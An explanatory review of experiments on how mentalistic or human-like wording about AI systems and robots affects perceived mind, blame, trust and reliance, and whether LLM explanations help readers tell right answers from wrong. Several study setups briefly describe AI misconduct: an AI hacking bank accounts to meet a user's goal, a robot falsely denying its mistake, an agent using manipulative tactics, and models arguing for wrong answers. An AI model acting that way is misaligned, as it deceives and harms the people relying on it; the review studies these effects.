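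### A model that "considers" the pollution

Hindennach and colleagues tested how readers respond to "make decisions" and "consider", two expressions they had picked out in their analysis of research papers. Participants read about an AI model that manages a farming company's potato fields. The model uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater in a dry season, and many people nearby fall seriously ill. One group read only this, while two other groups read it with a few extra words about how the model works. Everyone then answered the question "Was the AI model aware of the potential outcome?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

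| Version | Extra wording | Awareness, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | – |
| Mentalistic | The model "can make decisions"; on the pollution, "The model considers this" | 0.84 higher (0.41 to 1.28) |
| Non-mentalistic | The model takes in farm data and calculates which fertiliser maximises yield; the pollution "has an influence on the model's output" | 0.23 higher (−0.20 to 0.67) |

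The differences are in standard deviations on an underlying scale that the researchers estimated from the ratings, and the brackets give the range that contains the true difference with 95 per cent probability. An effect of 0.84 is large for a change of a few words. The researchers removed about a third of the people they recruited, mainly for failing attention checks, which left 199 participants in five groups of only about 40 each.

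The remaining two groups read an older version of the story, in which a robot called Jarvis either "knows" or "does not know" about the pollution. Their awareness ratings differed by 2.70 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of "considers". A large difference is unsurprising, since one group had read that Jarvis knew and the other that it didn't. The main result may have a similar, less dramatic explanation. "The model considers this" almost says that the model was aware of the pollution, so people who rated it as aware may have been correctly reporting the story, much as viewers report that Donald Duck is angry.

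Even on that reading, the result is a problem for anyone who writes explanations. The two versions were meant to describe the same model, but readers of the mentalistic one had a stronger impression that the model had been aware of the harm.

### Companions, tools and machines

Chen and colleagues tested a much longer message, using videos about language models that ran just under five minutes. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video covered the tasks that models are good for, and the companion video presented models as possible social companions with agency and intentions. All three had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and short account of how models learn from data.

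| Capacities rated from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| "Cognitive", such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional", such as self-awareness and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| "Physiological" | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, so its viewers might have been repeating what they had heard. But the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five. Viewers had inferred other capacities from the ones in the video, which is the second step in the critics' argument. This did not extend to bodily capacities, which they still rated at the bottom of the scale.

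The difference is statistically clear but fairly small. The companion video moved the average by 0.36 on a scale spanning six points. Ratings depended far more on the kind of capacity than on the video. Across all the groups, cognitive capacities averaged 4.60 and emotional ones 1.75. Even people who had watched the five-minute companion video rated language models, on average, near the bottom of the scale for emotional capacities.

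These three groups of capacities were derived from the participants' own answers. "Having intentions" and "holding beliefs" fell into the emotional group, with self-awareness and free will, while "knowing things" and "reasoning about things" fell into the cognitive group. This fits Weisman and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary people take "belief" to mean more than philosophers do. A robot that says "I know the charger is in ward 3" would be claiming an ability that most people already attribute to machines. If it said "I believe" instead, it might be claiming more, even though the phrase sounds more modest.

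Videos describing language models as machines or tools did not reliably change how much mind people saw in them, compared with the group that watched no video, which averaged 2.44. Scores for emotional and bodily capacities had little room to fall, but scores for cognitive capacities had plenty. The study therefore does not support critics who recommend mechanical language to stop people from seeing minds in machines, though it does suggest that companion language is worth avoiding.

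The people who saw the most mind in the models also did not trust them the most. Trust in the models' outputs averaged 4.77 out of 7 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, compared with 4.70 with no video), perhaps because those videos contained something a user could apply.

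These videos are about language models in general. Nobody in the study watched a system do anything or read its reason for doing it, so the results can't be applied directly to a robot that explains why it turned round in a corridor. In one respect, the companion video is a much stronger cue than two mental words in a sentence, but its viewers saw it only once, and a nurse might hear her robot's explanations twenty times a day. The effect isn't a fluke of one sample, since Chen and colleagues found it again with 604 new people nine months later.

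The companion video's friendliness may also explain part of its effect. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. A model's apparent warmth and apparent understanding of the person's point of view predicted how human-like people found it, but its apparent competence did not. If the same holds for Chen's viewers, a video about an emotionless planner with intentions of its own might have affected them less.

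### "I" or "the system"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested a very small change in wording, replacing "I" with "the system". They had 2,165 American adults put 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. One question was whether to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol. Every reply began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half, and the answers that followed were identical. Half of each group also heard a synthetic female voice read the reply aloud.

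The pronoun made no difference to the Godspeed score or to how trustworthy people found the system overall. The voice raised the Godspeed score by roughly 0.7 of a point out of 25. The study had enough participants to detect all but a very small effect of "I" on that score.

The effect of "I" seemed to depend on the topic. When the system used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues mention only the medication result in their abstract, which makes the pronoun look more persuasive than it was. Since "I" had no effect on average, a gain on one topic had to come with a loss elsewhere, and it is hard to see why "I" would reassure people about medication and worry them about careers. It is probably best to treat the pattern as noise until someone repeats it.

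In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) later re-analysed 1,485 of the same participants by generation, so their paper is not a separate test. The pronoun again made no difference to the Godspeed score. Age mattered more than either the pronoun or the voice. Participants aged 18 to 26 scored about 1.1 points below the average of the four generations, and they also trusted the system less.

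The new paper reports people's reasons for thinking the system was or wasn't like a real person. Of 400 answers the researchers sorted, 198 mentioned its conversational style, 106 a fixed belief about what machines can be, and 102 the quality of what it said. One participant wrote, "The system isn't human [it's] an AI", a view that the choice of pronoun is unlikely to change.

Changing one word in an introductory phrase is a weak test of mental language, especially since both versions used the verb "found". Still, the three experiments can be roughly ordered by the size of their effects. Telling people that a robot knows about a danger, rather than that it doesn't, has a very large effect on how aware they rate it. Telling them that a model "considers" the danger has a smaller but still substantial effect. Using "I" alone had no detectable effect in a study of 2,165 people. Wording seems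 to change people's beliefs about a machine to the extent that it gives them information about the machine's mind, and first-person grammar adds very little.

"I believe the charger is in ward 3" falls between "I" and "considers": it has a mental verb, but the verb introduces an ordinary fact about a map. On this evidence, the sentence would probably lead a nurse to think that the robot keeps track of chargers, which is true, and would do much less to persuade her that the robot is conscious. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared such a sentence with "stored charger position: ward 3".

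### Who gets the blame

Malle and others proposed the path model of blame in 2014, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies it to AI. In this model, people ask what caused the harm and whether the agent intended it. If the harm was unintentional, they ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and was able to. An AI described as "considering" the pollution seems aware of it, and so better able to prevent it than one that only calculates yields, so it should attract more blame.

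In the fertiliser experiment, mentalistic wording made readers more inclined to call the model aware but barely changed how responsible they held it. Readers of the mentalistic version at first rated the model's responsibility 0.18 of a standard deviation higher than readers with no explanation did, with a range from −0.38 to 0.72.

Everyone then read that the AI experts who created the model knew about the fertiliser's side effects. Participants rated the experts' responsibility and then rated the model's again. Those who had seen no explanation lowered their rating of the model by 0.43. For readers of the mentalistic version, the estimated change was 0.46 higher, which cancels the fall. Because these readers still held the model responsible after considering its makers' part, Hindennach and colleagues conclude that mental wording conceals human responsibility.

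The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The range for the 0.46 runs from −0.17 to 1.08, so we can't rule out that the mentalistic wording had no effect. Readers of that version also rated the experts as 0.54 less responsible than other readers did, but that range includes zero too. "Conceals" is also a strong word, since even these readers held the experts more responsible than the model.

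In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) ran a second test, using two versions of a news story about Dr. A.I., a fictional medical chatbot. In both, the chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure, several people end up in hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" advice from "what it knew" and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed it to provide advice from the company's data, and it generated a dangerous recommendation. The 122 students who remembered the story well enough rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

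| Responsibility of | Chatbot as agent | Chatbot as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages are practically the same. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor summary because many people answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. Using a statistical model suited to such answers, they found that the agent wording raised the responsibility assigned to the AI among students with little experience of AI (p = 0.032). They also report that it lowered the responsibility assigned to the company, although the plain averages go slightly the other way. Neither finding is secure, because the study had only 122 people and the results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

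The idea that experience protects people is still worth following up, and experience mattered more than wording in this study. The quarter of students with the least experience of AI gave the chatbot an average of 60, whichever version they had read, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. A hospital worried about nurses blaming the robot might therefore do more good by giving them experience with it than by changing its wording.

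Agent wording can also move responsibility from one person to another. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with machine learning, for $432,500, and much of the publicity credited the algorithm. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) told people about a similar case and described the software as either an artist's tool or an AI artist. Describing it as an artist made it seem more human-like and more responsible for the work. People then held the human artist who had used it less responsible, but held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. They divided fines and prize money between the humans in the same way.

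If that result carried over to the hospital, agent wording would reduce the blame on the nurse who sent the robot on its delivery and increase the blame on the developers. But the two descriptions in Epstein and colleagues differed in more than their verbs. An artist who uses a tool does more of the work than one who starts an AI artist, so people may have sensibly divided the credit according to the story they read.

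A larger test of whether wording changes how people assign responsibility found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages of real articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited to sound either human-like or plain. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

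Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three rankings of responsibility, and was inconclusive for the other.

To check that a single reading session could change people's opinions, a further group of 97 read articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI. They became more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so the method can detect a change of opinion on those two questions. It is less clear that it can detect a change in blame, because the alarming articles also left people's rankings of users and developers unchanged. Perhaps nothing people read in half an hour would change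 those rankings. The study also didn't measure whether people believed AI systems have minds, so it can't show whether the edited articles changed that belief.

A system's actions seem to affect blame more reliably than the words used to describe it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment based on a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. People judged the system more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame and whether it could have foreseen the harm. A fifth of their explanations mentioned the system's autonomy. The story included no developer to blame, so the result shows only how people divide fault between a system and a user who gave it an innocent instruction.

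People who blame a machine may also expect its makers to pay for the harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reviews research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. A hospital's lawyers may care more about who people think should pay than about how they rate a robot's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

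### Blame when the system explains itself

In all of these stories, a narrator describes the machine. An explanation from the machine itself might make it look like a capable agent, which should increase the blame it receives. Or the explanation might reduce that blame by giving users a chance to notice the error, so that they feel they should have caught it themselves.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. Whether an AI system was explainable did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. Blame for the system depended mostly on whether people thought that blaming a machine was a suitable response to harm. An explanation from the system would presumably not change the view of someone who finds that idea absurd.

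Small effects in this area can easily disappear from one experiment to the next. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, had people use an app to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, then imagine that they had followed its advice and poisoned a friend. In the first experiment, with 410 people, the app gave some of them visual explanations, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that had influenced it and showed similar mushrooms. These people blamed the AI less than those who got no explanation (3.72 out of 7 compared with 4.15). In the second experiment, with 501 people, none of three kinds of visual explanation made a significant difference.

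Participants in the second experiment also rated how much they agreed that the AI had a mind of its own, free will and the ability to make decisions. Those who agreed more held the AI more responsible, and those who held it more responsible blamed it more. This fits the critics' account, although the researchers only measured these opinions and didn't change them. Two other results fit it less well. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63), whereas one would expect a negative correlation if blaming the AI drew blame away from its developers. How much people blamed the AI was also unrelated to how much they blamed themselves.

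*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) did find that explanations shift responsibility to the machine. Its 200 participants estimated prices with an AI system's help, and some could see which features had influenced each of the system's recommendations. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent placed more responsibility on it. The link between transparency and responsibility is again a correlation between people's opinions. The study also concerns responsibility for a decision that someone is about to make. People may be more willing to share that with a machine than to share blame for a poisoned friend.

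None of these explanations contained beliefs or desires. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* comes closest to studying a robot that gives its reasons. It reports three experiments with 3,596 people, in which a robot faces two conflicting norms and has to break one. A mere explanation gives the robot's reason for acting, and a justification adds the norm or value that the action upheld. For example, a hospital robot that abandons a delivery to stay with a patient who has fallen could explain that it stopped because it had detected a fall. To justify stopping, it could add that a patient's safety comes before punctuality.

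Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's trustworthiness more than explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the robot's choice. People still blamed the robot for breaking the norm. These studies varied the content of the reason, and they form a larger and more consistent body of evidence than the work on pronouns or mental verbs. The results also give developers a motive to supply a good justification after every failure, whether or not the value it cites influenced the robot's action.

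## Does seeing a mind make people trust or rely on the system?

Seeing a mind in a system could raise or lower trust, because perceived mind includes both agency and experience, and people could respond to them in opposite ways. A nurse who thinks her robot has a mind might trust it with more, as she would a capable colleague, or with less, if she thinks that something with feelings could be moody or biased. Critics of mental language usually expect it to increase trust.

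### Taking advice from ChatGPT

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) compared the mental states that 410 American adults attributed to ChatGPT with how often they took its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how far they thought ChatGPT has conscious experiences and how capable they thought it is of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. About half gave the ratings first, and the rest answered the questions first.

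The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5 per cent of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers (62.7 per cent). It contradicted participants on about 15 of the 40 questions, and they switched their answer in 58 per cent of those cases.

Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and 43 per cent gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness. Their ratings were related to their behaviour in three ways:

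- People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often.
- People who attributed more experience to it took its advice less often.
- People who thought it more conscious did not take more advice. The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

The result for consciousness may combine those for intelligence and experience, because people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to attribute more of each to it. The result for experience is the least certain. It only just reached statistical significance in the planned analysis (p = 0.042), although a Bayesian analysis supported it more strongly. Most people also rated experience near the bottom of the scale, so the result depends heavily on the minority who rated it higher.

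All three results are correlations, since the study did not change what participants believed about ChatGPT. Someone who has had years of good answers from it might call it intelligent and also follow its advice, without the opinion causing the behaviour. Similarly, people who often used companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT more conscious and took less of its advice, but something else about them could explain both. People who have just followed ChatGPT's advice might also justify this to themselves by rating it as intelligent. The average ratings hardly depended on which task came first, which is some evidence against this.

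Someone who rates ChatGPT highly on "intelligence", which includes "knowing" and "memory", is close to saying that it knows the populations of countries. The link between these ratings and taking its advice may therefore reflect an ordinary judgment of competence and have little to do with seeing a mind. The advice was no better than the participants' own guesses, and switching to it left their accuracy practically unchanged, at 63.1 per cent.

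### Telling people what a bot can do

In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) varied how they described a robot to test for causal effects. Participants played two games with the robot for money. In the dictator game, the participant decides how much to give the robot, which can't do anything in return, so the gift measures altruism. In the trust game, the experimenters triple whatever the participant sends, and the robot decides how much to give back. A participant who sends $1 gets back $1.50 if the robot returns half of the tripled amount, and nothing if it keeps it all.

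In the key experiment, 150 people read that the robot was either "capable" or "not capable" of feeling pain (experience), and either capable or not capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control" (agency). People gave more in the dictator game, which measures altruism, when the robot was described as able to feel pain, whether or not it was also described as able to plan. They sent more in the trust game when it was described as able to plan, regardless of whether it could feel pain.

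Every participant read that the robot was "capable" or "not capable" of both abilities, so there was no comparison group without a description. Trust may have fallen among people who read that the robot couldn't plan or control itself, rather than risen among those who read that it could. It would also be sensible to send less money to a robot that might not be able to decide to return any. And the trust game measures whether people expect a partner to share, whereas a nurse who acts on a robot's report of a fall is relying on its accuracy.

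An earlier experiment by the same team, with 730 people, used pictures of six robot faces instead of descriptions. The faces ranged from very machine-like to very human-like. People sent more money in the trust game to faces rated higher for agency, and more in the dictator game to faces rated higher for experience. But this pattern is based on only six averages, one for each face. People also found the faces with more perceived agency more pleasant (a correlation of 0.90), so they may have sent those faces more money because they found them more pleasant.

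Making a system more human-like without telling people about its abilities seems to have much less effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a version of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, an informal style, a warm manner and varied reply speeds. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a factual tone.

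People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but no higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness. In a trust game with real stakes, they entrusted the same amount to both versions. The evidence favoured no effect by at least 12 to 1 in every comparison. People did write longer messages to the more human-like chatbot. The averages may hide differences between countries, since human-like design seemed to raise self-reported trust in Brazil and lower it in Japan. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, so this difference needs to be tested again.

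A chatbot's competence affects trust much more than its warmth does. Kadambi and colleagues instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each quality. Trust ratings rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale between the least and most competent versions, and by 0.6 between the coldest and warmest. Yet warmth made the chatbot seem more human-like, and competence did not. Instructing the chatbot to share the user's feelings also made it seem more human-like but had no effect on trust. The more competent versions gave better answers, so much of the extra trust in them was presumably justified.

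Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions by text with either a language model or another participant. The language model persuaded them 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser 65 per cent. Everyone agrees that human advisers have minds, but this evidently wasn't enough to make people follow their advice more often than the model's, which may have been better argued.

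### Relying on answers after a video

Chen and colleagues tested reliance directly in their second study. They showed 604 people with little experience of language models either no video or one of the earlier videos, which presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then answered eight factual questions from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, with help from the fictional model Theta. Theta was again wrong half the time, but now half of its answers also contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered that it was possible to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that the government had completely banned it.

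The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it hardly affected how often they gave the same answer as Theta. They did so 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 per cent after the machine video, 74.4 per cent after the tool video and 75.8 per cent after no video. These differences were not statistically significant.

The machine video did change how people responded to contradictions.

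| Agreed with Theta when its answer was | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Machine video | 87.3% | 57.1% |

Everyone relied less on contradictory answers, especially people who had watched the machine video. This is the best evidence so far that mechanistic language can make people more careful, but it comes from a five-minute lesson on how models generate text, which teaches users far more than a robot would by replacing "I believe" with "stored position".

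The extra care also had no visible benefit in this experiment. The researchers had designed the contradictory answers to be correct as often as the consistent ones, so a contradiction didn't indicate whether Theta was wrong. Across all the groups, people were right about 45 per cent of the time with either kind of answer. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error, so noticing it would be more useful.

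Chen and colleagues found the same split as Colombatto and colleagues. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while emotional capacities made no significant difference. The cognitive link was weak. For someone who agreed with Theta 75 per cent of the time, rating cognitive capacities one point higher on the seven-point scale would correspond to agreeing about 78 per cent of the time. In the first study, the companion video had raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. Even if seeing a more capable mind does cause reliance, the video would have raised agreement by only one or two percentage points, too little for this study to detect reliably. The video's lack of effect on reliance therefore suggests that any effect of such messages is small, but it doesn't rule out a causal link.

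Opinions also changed with use. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities before working with Theta gave an average of 5.83, and those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. The drop was similar among people who had seen the tool video. A few contradictory answers may have been enough to weaken the impression a video had given.

### Apologies, denials and leftover cookies

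Seeing a robot as able to feel seems to matter more when the robot has to make up for a mistake. Esterwood and Robert had 400 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. Before the task, participants rated how much they thought the robot could feel and how much it could plan and act on purpose. The robot then fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked each box's serial number against the one on a screen. In most groups the robot brought the wrong box three times. After each mistake, it apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), promised to do better, denied the mistake or stayed silent.

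Apologies worked better on people who attributed more experience to the robot. For each extra point on the experience scale, the change in trust after a mistake and an apology was 0.44 points more favourable, compared with 0.32 for denials, 0.15 for silence and almost zero for promises. Only the apology differed significantly from silence, so the result for denials is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Perceived agency did not significantly affect how well any of the responses worked, even promises, which the researchers had expected to depend on it.

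Esterwood and Robert suggest that an apology seems sincere only if people believe the robot can feel regret. This would explain why perceiving a capacity to feel went with more trust here but with less advice-taking in the ChatGPT study, where the advice concerned facts such as the population of Colombia and sincerity was irrelevant. However, this is another correlation, since participants already had their own views of the robot's mind, and people who readily see feelings in a robot may also be more forgiving.

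The robot's accuracy in bringing the right box stayed at 70 per cent whether or not it apologised, so any trust that an apology restored had nothing to do with how well the robot worked. Its denial was false: "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." The researchers warn that effective trust repair can lead people to trust a robot when they shouldn't.

A robot can also present itself as more human than people will accept. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. They asked people to imagine that a stranger or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The stranger or robot explained that it had been having food with friends and there were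 some cookies left over.

The 292 participants found this explanation much less plausible from the robot (2.75 out of 7) than from the human (5.45). People who found it less plausible suspected worse intentions, trusted the speaker less and were less willing to eat the cookie. The researchers conclude that the robot's implausible explanation reduced trust in it. But they measured plausibility without varying it for the same robot, so people who were suspicious from the start might have rated everything poorly. Even if the explanation did reduce trust in the robot, people on average still considered it as well-meaning and honest as the human, and more competent and reliable.

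The danger is greatest for explanations like that of Pisaneschi and colleagues' robot, which called a bed a cosy place to rest. People don't expect a wheeled base to need comfort, so a listener might find the remark charming or might wonder why somebody programmed it. "I believe the charger is in ward 3" is a more plausible statement from a robot.

### Why stated trust and reliance can differ

"Trust" covers several judgments. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, separated three of them: ability (whether a system is competent), integrity (whether it is honest and principled) and benevolence (whether it has the user's interests in mind). They showed 270 Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. For half the participants, it also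 gave a short rationale under the heading "Why this analysis".

Displaying three functions made the assistant seem more versatile, but did not reliably make it seem more intelligent or trustworthy. The rationale did not reliably affect any of these judgments, or how person-like the assistant seemed. About a quarter of the people who received a rationale didn't report seeing one, which may have weakened its effect. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that just any explanation will make a system seem intelligent.

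People's ratings of the assistant were more closely related to one another than to what they had seen. Those who thought it more intelligent also rated it higher for ability (a standardised coefficient of 0.65), integrity (0.49) and benevolence (0.36). After controlling for perceived intelligence, those who found it more person-like rated it higher only for benevolence (0.34). All these ratings came from one questionnaire, and calling a system "competent" on the intelligence scale is very close to trusting its ability.

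This may help explain a puzzling result from Colombatto and colleagues. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took slightly less of it (−0.10). If consciousness makes a system seem better disposed towards its users, they might report more trust and still see no reason to accept its answer to a question about two populations. Colombatto and colleagues didn't measure perceived benevolence, so this is only a possible explanation. Questionnaires can still be useful, since people who said they trusted ChatGPT on the population questions followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.58).

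Learning something bad about a system can also change people's opinion of it more than their plans to use it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that shows users an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who saw these disclosures trusted the agent's good intentions much less than people who didn't (3.51 compared with 5.02), but the two groups differed less in how much they intended to rely on its advice. People may also like a source of advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when they had an incentive to choose well.

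Reliance also depends on what other information a person has. Someone with no idea whether Colombia or Germany has more people loses nothing by switching to ChatGPT's answer, even if they trust it very little, while a person who is sure of the answer may ignore a system they trust a great deal.

People often can't tell whether relying on a system is helping them. In a series of five conversations, Jones and colleagues had a language model always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. When they didn't, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, with no reliable difference. Participants in the ChatGPT study never learned the correct answers, and those who received more accurate advice were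 no more likely to follow it.

A nurse can often tell whether a robot navigates well, because she sees whether it reaches the charger. She can rarely tell whether its warning that a patient may fall was right, so she may have to judge the warning mostly by her impression of how much the robot knows. A confident "I know" could therefore affect her reliance more than any hint that the robot has feelings, although none of these experiments tested that wording.

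## Do fluent explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A nurse who can't check a robot's warning that a patient may fall can still read the robot's explanation. If explanations of right warnings differ noticeably from explanations of wrong ones, they will help her decide which warnings to act on. If they all sound equally sensible, they may only make her act on more warnings. Researchers can test this by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers from a language model, varying the explanations, and counting how many right and wrong answers people accept.

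### Exam answers that readers could not check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to check the answer. The participants had finished secondary school, and the problems came from India's JEE Advanced, an engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One problem was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

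The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. One group saw only R1's answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation:

- The full trace was R1's own intermediate text.
- For the summary, another model condensed the trace to fewer than 250 words.
- For the one-sided explanation, a separate model called DeepSeek V3 received the problem and R1's answer, and argued that the answer was correct even when it was wrong.
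- For the two-sided explanation, V3 argued both that the answer might be correct and that it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each case.

The main measure is the false trust rate: of the answers a user judges correct, the share that are wrong. Because half of R1's answers were wrong, the rate follows directly from how often people accepted right and wrong answers:

false trust rate = W / (R + W),

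where R is the percentage of right answers that people accepted and W is the percentage of wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, people accepted 74 per cent of right answers and 58 per cent of wrong ones, so the rate was 58 / (74 + 58) = 43.9 per cent. With no explanation, it was 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer, or accepted them all, would score about 50 per cent.

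| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

These figures are more favourable to ordinary explanations than the paper's conclusions are. Palod and colleagues write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the rate of false trust was highest with no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people who saw only an answer knew too little to judge it. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped people judge.

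They also call traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that people accepted more answers, right or wrong. That description fits the one-sided explanation, the only format that raised acceptance of both right answers (by 13.6 points) and wrong ones (by 3.8). *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a similar result for reasoning with highlights, which helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive. The description doesn't fit full traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones practically unchanged.

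The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7.3 points compared with no explanation. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, by smaller amounts, although the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only format that did so. Overall, people judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly with either the two-sided explanation or the full trace, compared with 53.8 per cent with no explanation.

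These comparisons are imprecise because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. The difference between two rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, or more if each person's judgments tended to go the same way. The only differences close to that size are the increases in acceptance of right answers with full traces and with one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these figures. The study can't reliably rank the four kinds of explanation, and it gives only suggestive evidence that explanations arguing both sides protect people from accepting wrong answers.

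Testing people with an AI system that is wrong half the time also makes explanations that increase scepticism look more useful. If acceptance rates stayed the same with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, readers of full traces would judge 72 per cent of answers correctly. Readers of two-sided explanations would judge 66 per cent correctly, because they would reject almost a third of the right answers. In practice, people would probably trust a more accurate system more.

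It is not obvious why a two-sided explanation would help, since V3 wasn't told which answers were wrong. Perhaps the case against an answer is more convincing when there is a real mistake to find. For example, R1 got the integral right, and V3's case against it listed slips somebody might make, such as a sign error halfway through. A careful reader could notice that R1 had made none of them. The study didn't test this idea, and the two-sided text was also up to twice as long as the one-sided text.

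Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves.

| Answers judged correctly by people who said they | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
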